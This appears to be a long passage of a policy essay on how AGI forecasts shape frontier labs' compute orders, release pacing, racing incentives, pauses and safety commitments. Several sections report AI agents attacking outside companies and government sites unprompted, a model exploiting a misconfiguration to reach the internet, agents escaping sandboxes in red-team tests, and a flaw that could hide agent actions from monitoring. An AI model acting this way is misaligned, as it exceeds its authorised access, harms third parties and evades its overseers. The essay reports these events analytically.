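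Growth within the year was very uneven. Digitec reports that Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 per cent from the first quarter to the second, and by 47 per cent from the second to the third. Over a full year, the first rate would multiply revenue by about 35 and the second by about 4.7, which is close to the fivefold growth in Amodei's bankruptcy example. If the second rate continued, Anthropic's annualised revenue at the end of 2027 would be about $490 billion, less than half of what it would need to pay for $1 trillion of compute.

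A shortage of capacity may have caused part of the slowdown, in which case the slowdown is weak evidence about demand. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic was pressing its suppliers in October to open data centres faster, and puts the gain from each month saved at $1.3 billion. Anthropic would not gain from opening early unless it had customers waiting. But its costs grew faster than its revenue in the third quarter, and it went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, which Digitec attributes to higher compute costs.

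By then Anthropic had ordered far more. In November 2025 it announced plans to spend $50 billion on data centres in the United States. In April 2026 it signed contracts for up to five gigawatts of Amazon's capacity and for about 3.5 gigawatts of Google's chips, to be delivered between 2027 and 2031. Parekh puts Anthropic's total capacity at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 and 5 in 2026, rising to 9.5 in 2027 and over 15 in 2028. By November 2026 its purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute, came to $900.9 billion.

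The payments are spread over many years, so the orders are more cautious than they may look. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion is due before the end of 2030. That is roughly $110 billion a year, about a ninth of the $1 trillion a year that Amodei had refused to order. Anthropic has to pay $69.8 billion of it within twelve months, which is less than its annualised revenue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Amodei placed most of these orders after seeing much more demand than he had seen in February.

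Anthropic could also survive a larger loss by then. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised another $107.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. Together, these sums would cover more than three years of payments at the coming year's rate. Some of the new money came from companies that supply its compute, including Alphabet and Broadcom. If demand is lower than expected, they could lose money both as shareholders and as suppliers.

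The other half of the commitments falls after 2030, when forecasts of AGI differ most. Anthropic would need $602 billion in revenue to earn 20 per cent after tax on its commitments, according to a *Financial Times* calculation reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Set $602 Billion Revenue Test* (2026). This is presumably a yearly figure, since a total of $602 billion would not cover the commitments. It is more than seven times Anthropic's annualised revenue in October.

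Investors were divided. In the weeks before Anthropic's listing, AI shares had lost some of their gains because of worries about capital spending and weaker demand, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Yet *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares ended their first day 17 per cent above the offer price while American share indexes were at seven-month lows. Lenders may be harder to please. The investment firm Blackstone expects rating agencies to rate Anthropic's debt BB+, just below investment grade, so Anthropic would have to pay higher interest. Lenders lose money if the company fails and get the same interest however large demand is, whereas shareholders' potential gains rise with demand without limit. Lenders therefore care much more about the left-hand side of the purchase table.

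### What one year can prove

At the end of June, Amodei seemed to have bought much too little computing capacity. Three months later, growth had slowed to a rate at which a $1 trillion order would have ruined Anthropic. The decision he explained in February was the same in both quarters, so it cannot have been wise in only one of them.

Suppose that demand in the worked example turns out to be $2,000 billion. The company that bought $1,000 billion of capacity makes $1,000 billion, and the one that bought $300 billion makes less than a third as much. If the best evidence beforehand gave that demand a 10 per cent chance, the larger order had an expected loss of $420 billion and the company was lucky, even though the purchase will look brilliant. Companies that made similar bets and lost may have gone out of business, and so be missing from the comparison.

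Demand turned out to be $2,000 billion, which was six times as likely under the optimistic leader's forecast as under the other leader's. A board that had trusted the two forecasts equally should now put about 86 per cent of its confidence in the optimistic one, and give it more weight when placing the next order. But the result does not show that a company unable to survive a $400 billion loss should have risked one.

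To judge a purchase fairly, a board needs to know what the company believed when it signed. The board could record the probabilities the company assigned to different levels of demand, the largest loss it could bear and the cancellation terms, then compare several years of orders with what happened. Anthropic's results for 2026 are only an early part of such a record, because the $1 trillion a year of compute that Amodei declined to order would not have started running until the end of 2027.

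## Should a company that expects AGI soon speed up, release in steps or slow down?

Once a company has compute, it must decide how quickly to use it to build better models. Expecting AGI soon is not enough to decide this. In 2023 OpenAI saw advantages in an early AGI and planned to release its models step by step. Zuckerberg builds for the most optimistic date so that Meta will not be left behind. Amodei, who has given some of the earliest dates of any chief executive, asked the whole industry in September 2026 to slow down. Each policy depends on a further premise that people with identical timelines can disagree about.

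### OpenAI's plan to release in steps

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023), OpenAI proposed to release each more powerful system, see what happened when people used it, and apply the lessons to the next one. This would give governments and the public time to adapt while the stakes were still fairly low. OpenAI also thought it was hard to plan without practical experience, because most expert predictions about AI had been wrong. It promised to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and to change the plan significantly if the harms of releasing models, such as speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

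The plan sorted possible futures by whether AGI comes soon or late and whether takeoff is slow or fast. Many people at OpenAI thought early AGI with a slow takeoff was the safest combination, according to a copy of the plan on the AI Alignment Forum, *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*. They expected developers to coordinate more easily if AGI came early. The descriptions below extend the same reasoning to the other three combinations.

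| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| AGI soon | OpenAI's preference: time to correct mistakes after AGI, and easier coordination | Little time to prepare, and little time to react |
| AGI late | Time before and after AGI, but harder coordination | Time to prepare, then a sudden jump |

Late AGI with a slow takeoff looks at least as safe as OpenAI's choice of early AGI with a slow takeoff, since it gives everyone more time. But OpenAI had a reason to prefer early AGI, because it thought a slow takeoff was less likely if AGI came late.

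Releasing in steps also works only if what a company learns from one model applies to the next. OpenAI later became more confident that it does. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* reports that the company stopped expecting AGI to arrive all at once and now sees it as a series of small improvements, so it wants to learn about safety from today's systems. If those lessons don't carry over, a company could release many models without trouble and still be unprepared for the next one.

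Scott Alexander, in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, compared OpenAI's plan to an oil company's promise to do whatever environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Nobody can test such a promise until the threat arrives. OpenAI did hold back in 2026, but only after its agents had attacked another company. The attack happened during a test, so a policy of careful release could not have prevented it. A company that expects models to be dangerous before release also has to decide how fast to train them.

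### Does a compute overhang favour early AGI?

A compute overhang is a stock of computing capacity that developers could put to much better use if they had better methods. Suppose researchers discover how to build AGI while chips are scarce. They can run only a few copies until more chips are made. If they make the same discovery ten years later, they might run millions of copies at once and use them to improve AI. Takeoff would then be much faster. On this argument, a company makes the world safer by reaching AGI before the stock of chips has grown.

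Hurrying research reduces the overhang only if the stock of compute grows at the same rate whatever the company does. But frontier companies are building data centres largely because they expect very capable AI soon. On Parekh's figures, Anthropic's capacity will grow more than tenfold between 2025 and 2028. A company that hurries its research and buys compute on this scale may bring AGI forward without reducing the overhang.

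As a more direct remedy, OpenAI's 2023 plan suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the compute used to create new models. In 2025, OpenAI instead formed partnerships to get more compute.

Customers are using these chips, but a company can move compute from customers to research, and one that had just built AGI would have a strong reason to do so.

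Better methods can create an overhang too. If a discovery lets every chip do ten times as much useful work, the effective stock of compute grows tenfold without anyone buying more chips. Tenobrus, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR but was speaking personally, thinks a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

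The overhang is a better argument against long pauses than for early AGI. At the growth rate Parekh gives for 2027, Anthropic's computing capacity would rise by about 8 per cent during a six-week pause in training. If Anthropic stopped training for two years from the end of 2026 but kept its compute orders, it would resume with about three times as much capacity and could catch up on much of the postponed progress very quickly. To prevent this, a slowdown of that length would have to limit the growth of compute as well as training.

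### Going straight to superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two partners in June 2024. They planned to release nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence. Their researchers would not have to serve customers or keep up with rivals' products, but the company would give up the revenue and practical experience that OpenAI relied on. The plan makes sense if working on products would distract researchers more than it would help them learn, and if the company's money lasts.

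The later AGI arrives, the longer the money has to last. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, Sutskever said that long timelines would be a practical reason to change the plan. He expected AI that learns as well as a person in five to twenty years. If a company without products has enough money for five years, AGI is more likely than not to arrive before the money runs out according to Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, but unlikely to according to Ord's. Investors might provide more, but the company would have no sales to persuade them with.

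Sutskever's other reason for changing the plan was the value of people seeing powerful AI at work in the world. This reason applies whether superintelligence is three years away or twenty. He also said even a company that went straight for superintelligence would release it gradually at the end. He and OpenAI therefore disagreed mainly about when to start releasing in steps.

### Racing

A company may instead hurry because it fears that a rival will get there first. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the precipice* (2013). In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If the AI is unsafe,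 everyone suffers a disaster.

How hard the teams race depends on how much they mind losing, which is called enmity (e) in the model. A team values its own safe AI at 1, a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The other team can win only if its safety level is more than Δ below the leader's. If e is 1, it considers losing as bad as a disaster and is willing to take no precautions at all. The leader can then stay ahead only if its own safety level is no higher than Δ. For other values of e, the same reasoning gives

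leader's safety level = Δ / e, or 1 if Δ is greater than e.

| Leader's advantage (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 1 | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 20 per cent | None |
| 0.4 | 60 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 0.1 | 90 per cent | 80 per cent |

The main result is that extra teams, extra enmity and, more surprisingly, information about capabilities can each make a disaster more likely. When capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and e is 1, two teams that know neither their own capability nor the other's each choose a safety level of 0.5, while five such teams each choose 0.2. If the two teams learn both capabilities, the leader's average advantage is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent. Teams that learn they are almost level cut their precautions drastically.

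The model contains no dates. Its teams would behave the same way whether AGI were possible in 2028 or 2040, because they care about how far ahead or behind they are. But their beliefs about that gap can change when AGI arrives. If a higher score means finishing earlier, a leader that thinks its advantage has shrunk from 0.4 to 0.1 will drop 0.3 of its precautions and finish sooner, even if its rival is in fact still far behind. The rival may see this, conclude that AGI is closer than it thought, and hurry as well.

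People who defend racing often say that a company that holds back only hands the lead to someone else. In the model, they are partly right. If the leader's advantage is 0.4 and e is 1, a leader that insisted on full safety would lose. But its rival could then win with any safety level below 0.6, and would choose one just under that. The chance of disaster would be about 40 per cent, compared with 60 per cent if the leader had raced. The leader's restraint would therefore make everyone safer, provided the rival could see it. A rival that did not believe the leader was holding back might still take no precautions, and disaster would then be certain.

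The reply is more convincing if the rival would be careless even without pressure, a possibility the model leaves out. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that halting AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Anthropic had already weakened its own pause pledge in February 2026.

Amodei also doubts that safety only slows a company down. If it attracts good researchers, it also makes the team more capable. He asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and thinks it works best when Anthropic is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

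Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that even its own practices are far from adequate. He points out that Amodei accepts that a company can set an example from second place. Anthropic could therefore give up some of its lead without giving up its whole strategy.

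### Amodei's case for slowing down

A slowdown helps only if someone uses the time well. For this reason, Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. Models then could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares studying the alignment of those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models resemble the dangerous ones he expects closely enough for researchers to learn a great deal from them. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk.

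If this argument is right, a month of delay becomes more valuable as AGI approaches, at least until models are too dangerous to study safely. A company that expects AGI to be far off could therefore accept all of Amodei's reasoning and still see no need to slow down yet.

Amodei said he changed his mind partly because of the July incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems without being asked to. He also said that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, and he attributed this mainly to AI helping to build its successors. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the acceleration OpenAI saw in 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and compute, and less to automation, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026).

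The two men may each be right about their own company, but their explanations suggest different remedies. If automation is the main cause, companies should restrict how they use new models in research. If investment is the main cause, they would slow progress more by buying less compute. But Pachocki expects AI to help find improvements in pre-training as early as 2027, so the disagreement may not last long.

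Employees of frontier companies had already raised the question of pace in an open letter in July 2026. After Amodei's essay, several of his rivals agreed with him. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, and Hassabis called the essay the "right path forward", as Sharma (2026) reports in *From AI race to AI brakes*. In July, Hassabis had proposed an industry standards body to test frontier models before release. Zuckerberg, by contrast, implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

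Critics suspected that Amodei's call for a slowdown served Anthropic's interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei wrote. A limit on every company's speed would tend to preserve that lead. Altman's agreement counts somewhat against this suspicion, since OpenAI would gain less from keeping the companies' ranking unchanged. However, a chief executive risks little by endorsing a slowdown while it remains hypothetical.

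Governments showed little interest in a slowdown. President Trump said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. China's *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The accusation has some basis, because Amodei still wants export controls on chips, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He needs China's cooperation for a global slowdown but also wants to preserve an American lead, and each aim makes the other harder to achieve.

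### What made the companies pause

OpenAI and Anthropic held back work at least five times between August and November 2026.

| When | What the company held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| August, OpenAI | Some training for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | The July incident |
| August, Anthropic | Outside cyber evaluations and some higher-risk training, for several weeks | Probably incidents during its own tests |
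| September, OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models, for 11 days | A research model reaching the internet |
| September, OpenAI | The release of a successor to Astra | Worse results in safety tests |
| November, Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model, for at least six weeks | A precaution, with no incident |

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August measures. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models broke into three organisations during badly configured tests.

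OpenAI says it paused development in September because a research model had exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. News reports suggested a different cause. Condon wrote that OpenAI halted development hours after disclosing, on 25 September, that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites during the summer. But OpenAI later said it had resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause must therefore have begun around 20 September, before the disclosure.

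During those 11 days, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and blocked internet access before it resumed training. This is good evidence that even a short pause can be useful when engineers have a specific problem to fix, though most of the evidence comes from OpenAI itself. Earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

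Exame, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that Astra's successor had done worse in safety tests. OpenAI's decision not to release it depended on that result, so the company would have had the same reason to withhold the model no matter when its leaders expected AGI.

Only Anthropic's November delay was mainly a response to what might happen later. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that no security incident, or credible concern of one, had caused it. Anthropic wanted time to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment, and would wait longer if necessary. Expectations about the next few models clearly influenced the decision, though Anthropic did not tie the delay to a date for AGI.

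### Can the companies slow down together?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a company would need nearly nine such delays to gain a year, and two would use up a three-month lead if its rivals kept going. A single company can make time for repairs and better security, but it cannot gain Amodei's extra year or two for alignment unless the others slow down too.

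Anthropic has also adopted an experimental 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research into better capabilities. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the wait could become longer over time. If each new generation took three months and could not begin until the previous model was available for research, a two-week wait would slow progress by about 13 per cent. The real effect is probably smaller, because researchers can use older models in the meantime.

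On 22 November, Pachocki proposed that all developers agree not to pass a certain level of capability until they had reached a stated goal in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for today's methods of checking a model's written reasoning. He suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, and OpenAI published its own figures even though this showed competitors where it stood. In the race model, such information makes the race more dangerous if the teams are close. A binding limit would change that, because a company could no longer win by cutting its precautions to pass the limit first.

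The companies would first have to agree on the measurement. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces, or tokens, than OpenAI's do. Suppose a model from each company predicts a passage equally well, with a total error of 1,000 on the logarithmic scale. If OpenAI's model divides the passage into 1,250 tokens and Anthropic's into 1,600, their errors per token are 0.8 and about 0.63. Anthropic's model would seem closer to the limit without being more capable. Measuring the error per character would remove this distortion, but the companies would also need to use the same test passages.

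Perplexity also doesn't reflect improvements that companies make after pre-training. OpenAI's published figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and was far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training. A limit based on perplexity alone would have barely slowed that progress.

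Altman supports common limits, but Pachocki's essay announced no agreement with other companies. The pauses of 2026 do not seem to have slowed OpenAI's progress much, whatever their effect on security. OpenAI's figures show a large improvement in pre-training from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and another in a model it has not released.

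## Should commitments be triggered by dates, forecasts or measured capabilities?

OpenAI withheld Astra's successor after seeing its safety test results. A company that wants to commit itself before it has any results must say what will trigger the commitment. The trigger can be a date, a forecast (such as that a rival is probably within two years of AGI) or a measured capability (such as a model being able to help a novice make a biological weapon), and frontier companies have tried all three.

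| Trigger | Who decides that the moment has come | How a company could avoid it | When it comes too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Nobody has to | Leave the amount or the result vague | AI advances faster than the company expected when it chose the date |
| Forecast | Whoever makes the forecast | Pick a sceptical forecaster or a demanding definition | Forecasters change their minds late |
| Measured capability | Whoever runs and interprets the tests | Test weakly, or redefine the threshold | The safeguard takes longer to build than the capability takes to arrive |

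### Superalignment and other deadlines

In *Introducing Superalignment*, published on 5 July 2023, OpenAI gave itself four years to work out how to steer AI systems much smarter than people. It based this July 2027 deadline on a forecast that superintelligence, though it seemed far off, could arrive before 2030. But once published, the deadline would stay the same even if the forecast changed.

OpenAI also promised 20 per cent of the compute it had "secured to date". The opening of the announcement gave no schedule, but a later passage said OpenAI would dedicate the compute "over the next four years". A company could keep that promise by handing over nearly all of it in the final year. The promise also covered only compute secured by July 2023, and OpenAI kept buying more. If a company's compute triples every year, 20 per cent of what it has today is less than 1 per cent of what it will have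 in three years.

The team lasted about ten months. In May 2024, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had dissolved it and would fold it into wider research (cited in Goldman, 2024). About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work then told Fortune (2024) that it never received the promised compute, and that there was no clear way to calculate the 20 per cent. Even without these anonymous accounts, the promise's wording would have made it hard to check. If OpenAI had promised a specific number of chip-hours each quarter and published how many the team used, outsiders could have spotted a shortfall by October 2023.

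OpenAI still sets deadlines. Anyone can tell when a deadline has passed, but someone has to judge whether the company met it. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Based on its own measurements, it had just claimed to have reached an earlier goal, an "automated research intern" that does well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that people still had to intervene in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

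OpenAI's March 2028 target is for capability and has no matching safety target, but the company could use the date to schedule safety work. To be ready by then, a safeguard that takes 12 months to build would have to be started by March 2027, and one that takes 18 months by September 2026. If the research goes faster than planned, safeguards started on those dates would be late. Deadlines work best for things a company controls, such as its spending, hiring and publication of reports.

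### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. No other frontier company has made such a promise so plainly. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

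The Charter does not say who should make that estimate. Anthropic would be an obvious rival for OpenAI to assist. In early 2026, someone who trusted Amodei's forecast might have thought the clause was close to applying, while on Ord's distribution it was far from applying. OpenAI would also have to decide whether the rival was safety-conscious enough, and could avoid the obligation by deciding that it wasn't.

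If "success" means building AGI first, the clause is also least likely to apply when the race is closest. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that one of three equally placed companies will build AGI within two years. Each has only a 30 per cent chance of being first, so none passes the 50 per cent mark. If "success" instead means building AGI at all, even after another company has done so, several rivals might qualify at once, and OpenAI would have to choose which one to help.

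A forecast can also cross the trigger and then go back. A similar clause with a limit of four years instead of two would apply when the median forecast for AGI was less than four years away, because the chance of AGI within four years would then be above one half. By Kokotajlo's forecasts, it would have applied in April 2025, when his median was 2028, but not in January 2026, when his median was late 2030. A company that had stopped competing in 2025 would then have had to decide whether to start again. A clause like this needs a rule for reversals, for instance that several named forecasters must agree for six months before anything changes.

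The promise seems to stand, at least on paper. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that has followed OpenAI's restructuring, lists it in its *November update* as kept along with the rest of the Charter, and the text was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But in April, Altman (2026) set out five principles for the company in *Our principles* without mentioning the promise, an omission that Euronews (2026) contrasted with the 2018 text. Altman did not say that his principles replaced the Charter, and he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further. He did not say who would decide that such a period had begun.

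OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since made the clause harder to apply. When Astra came out on 3 September 2026, he told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026). If he is right, no rival can reach AGI before OpenAI, so the promise to help one no longer has any effect.

### Why Microsoft and OpenAI dropped their AGI clause

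For several years, large payments between Microsoft and OpenAI also depended on AGI's arrival rather than a forecast of it, but someone still had to judge whether it had arrived. According to TechTrenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, which cites press reports of the 2023 contract, the companies had defined AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profit. This definition is easier to check than most, but because of the diffusion lag, AI might not earn that much until years after it could do the work.

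In October 2025, Microsoft announced that OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with it until a panel of experts verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). An independent panel was a sensible addition because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would also have ended when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first (Willison, 2026). On 27 February 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed.

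Two months later, OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the arrangement. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments now run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and subject to a total cap, and that Microsoft keeps a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms that the AGI clause is gone. OpenAI had not declared AGI, so the panel never had a declaration to verify.

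Brockman welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" 129 days after the amendment. Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Under the old terms, the same remark could have started a dispute over a great deal of money. TechTrenches notes that OpenAI's launch materials left out its results on GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. GDPval is the OpenAI test that comes closest to the Charter's definition of AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

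Two well-advised companies with a lot at stake thus chose a date over a judgement about AGI. Microsoft said the reason was greater predictability, which is useful in a payment schedule. If AGI arrives in 2028 and the payments continue until 2030, neither company is harmed much, but a safeguard due in 2030 would be two years late.

### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky described another approach, in which capabilities trigger commitments. A company promises to have specific protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay development or release if it needs more time to prepare them. People with different timelines can support the same promise. Someone who thinks the capability is 20 years away expects the promise to impose little burden before then, while someone who expects it next year gets the protections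 if it does arrive that soon.

Frontier safety frameworks are company policies built on this idea. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. The table shows one threshold each from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (revised April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025). OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would rewrite its rules after the July incident.

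| Company | Threshold | What the company plans to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI research by AI has probably doubled the pace of progress | Much stronger security, central records of all critical AI development, alignment tests and, for heavily redacted risk reports, outside review |
| OpenAI | A model could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help ("Critical" in cybersecurity) | Apply safeguards during development as well as before release |
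| Google DeepMind | AI could fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a comparable cost | Watch for an earlier warning level, then prepare a response and tighten security |

These promises have changed what companies do. In May 2025, Anthropic switched on its "ASL-3" protections, including classifiers that screen users' questions and the model's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI slowed Astra's release to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the Critical level. It later released Astra but limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, Fried reports.

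OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and did real damage about seven weeks before OpenAI designated Astra as its first model at Critical, its highest level. Either the threshold was too high, or the tests found the capability too late, or less capable models can do serious harm when many of them work together. OpenAI would need a different remedy in each case.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. In the post that introduced version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models exist by the time such studies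 end. In cases like this it has applied the protections as a precaution.

Precaution is reasonable for a company that decides alone, but it gives rivals and governments little reason to follow. It also depends on the judgement of people who both run the tests and want to sell the model. They might try too few ways of getting a dangerous answer, or decide that a result falls just short of the threshold. A company can reduce this danger by stating beforehand which results would count as crossing the threshold and what it will do if the results are unclear.

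Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how open to interpretation a threshold can be. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". In July 2026 it clarified that AI might be speeding up research dramatically without crossing the threshold, if other factors were slowing progress enough to keep the overall pace constant. Anthropic argues that this trend could well continue without accelerating. That is plausible, but it means that people could lose much of their role in AI research before the threshold applied.

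It does define a doubled pace exactly. If developers normally use three times as much compute each year and make their methods three times as efficient, the yearly gain is ninefold. Doubling the pace fits two such years into one, for a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. By the time a company observes this, a safeguard that takes 12 months to build has to keep up with 24 months of progress at the old rate.

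### What Anthropic changed about pausing

Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February, separated what the company plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. It also publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

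The current version commits the company to delay only in certain competitive situations involving "highly capable" models, meaning those past the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic has committed itself to |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
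| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has strong safety measures | Delay until it matches them |
| A competitor is close and careless, or the evidence is unclear | No commitment to delay, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic's capability trigger now also depends on a forecast, because the company has to judge what its rivals will soon have. Like OpenAI under its Charter, it makes that judgement itself. It has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, so it doesn't have to when it is unsure. Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic will probably be in the last row most of the time.

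Anthropic said it made the change because thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, governments had acted slowly, and one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND thinks that defending against the most capable states would probably require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels so that they were easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose. It also argued that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace.

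Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if others did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have thought it was tying its own hands. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post cited his 2024 definition, which included a promise to delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as only if other companies delayed too. However, Karnofsky had warned in the same 2024 paper that voluntary commitments might bind only the responsible companies.

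Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* treats the change as a breach of trust. He objects that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous, and notes that Karnofsky was not at the company when it made them. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, is more favourable. GovAI prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep, and values the new roadmap and risk reports. But the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself, and GovAI worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

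Ambiguous tests are a poor reason to give up a promise to pause, because Anthropic had already dealt with ambiguity in biology by acting as if its models had crossed the threshold, and could have kept doing so. Competition is a stronger reason. If pausing alone would only hand the lead to a careless rival, people outside the company might also prefer that it not pause. But Anthropic knew about competition in 2023, and an if-then commitment matters most when it is hard to keep. If a company drops a promise before it becomes hard to keep, outsiders mainly learn from the promise what the company would like to do.

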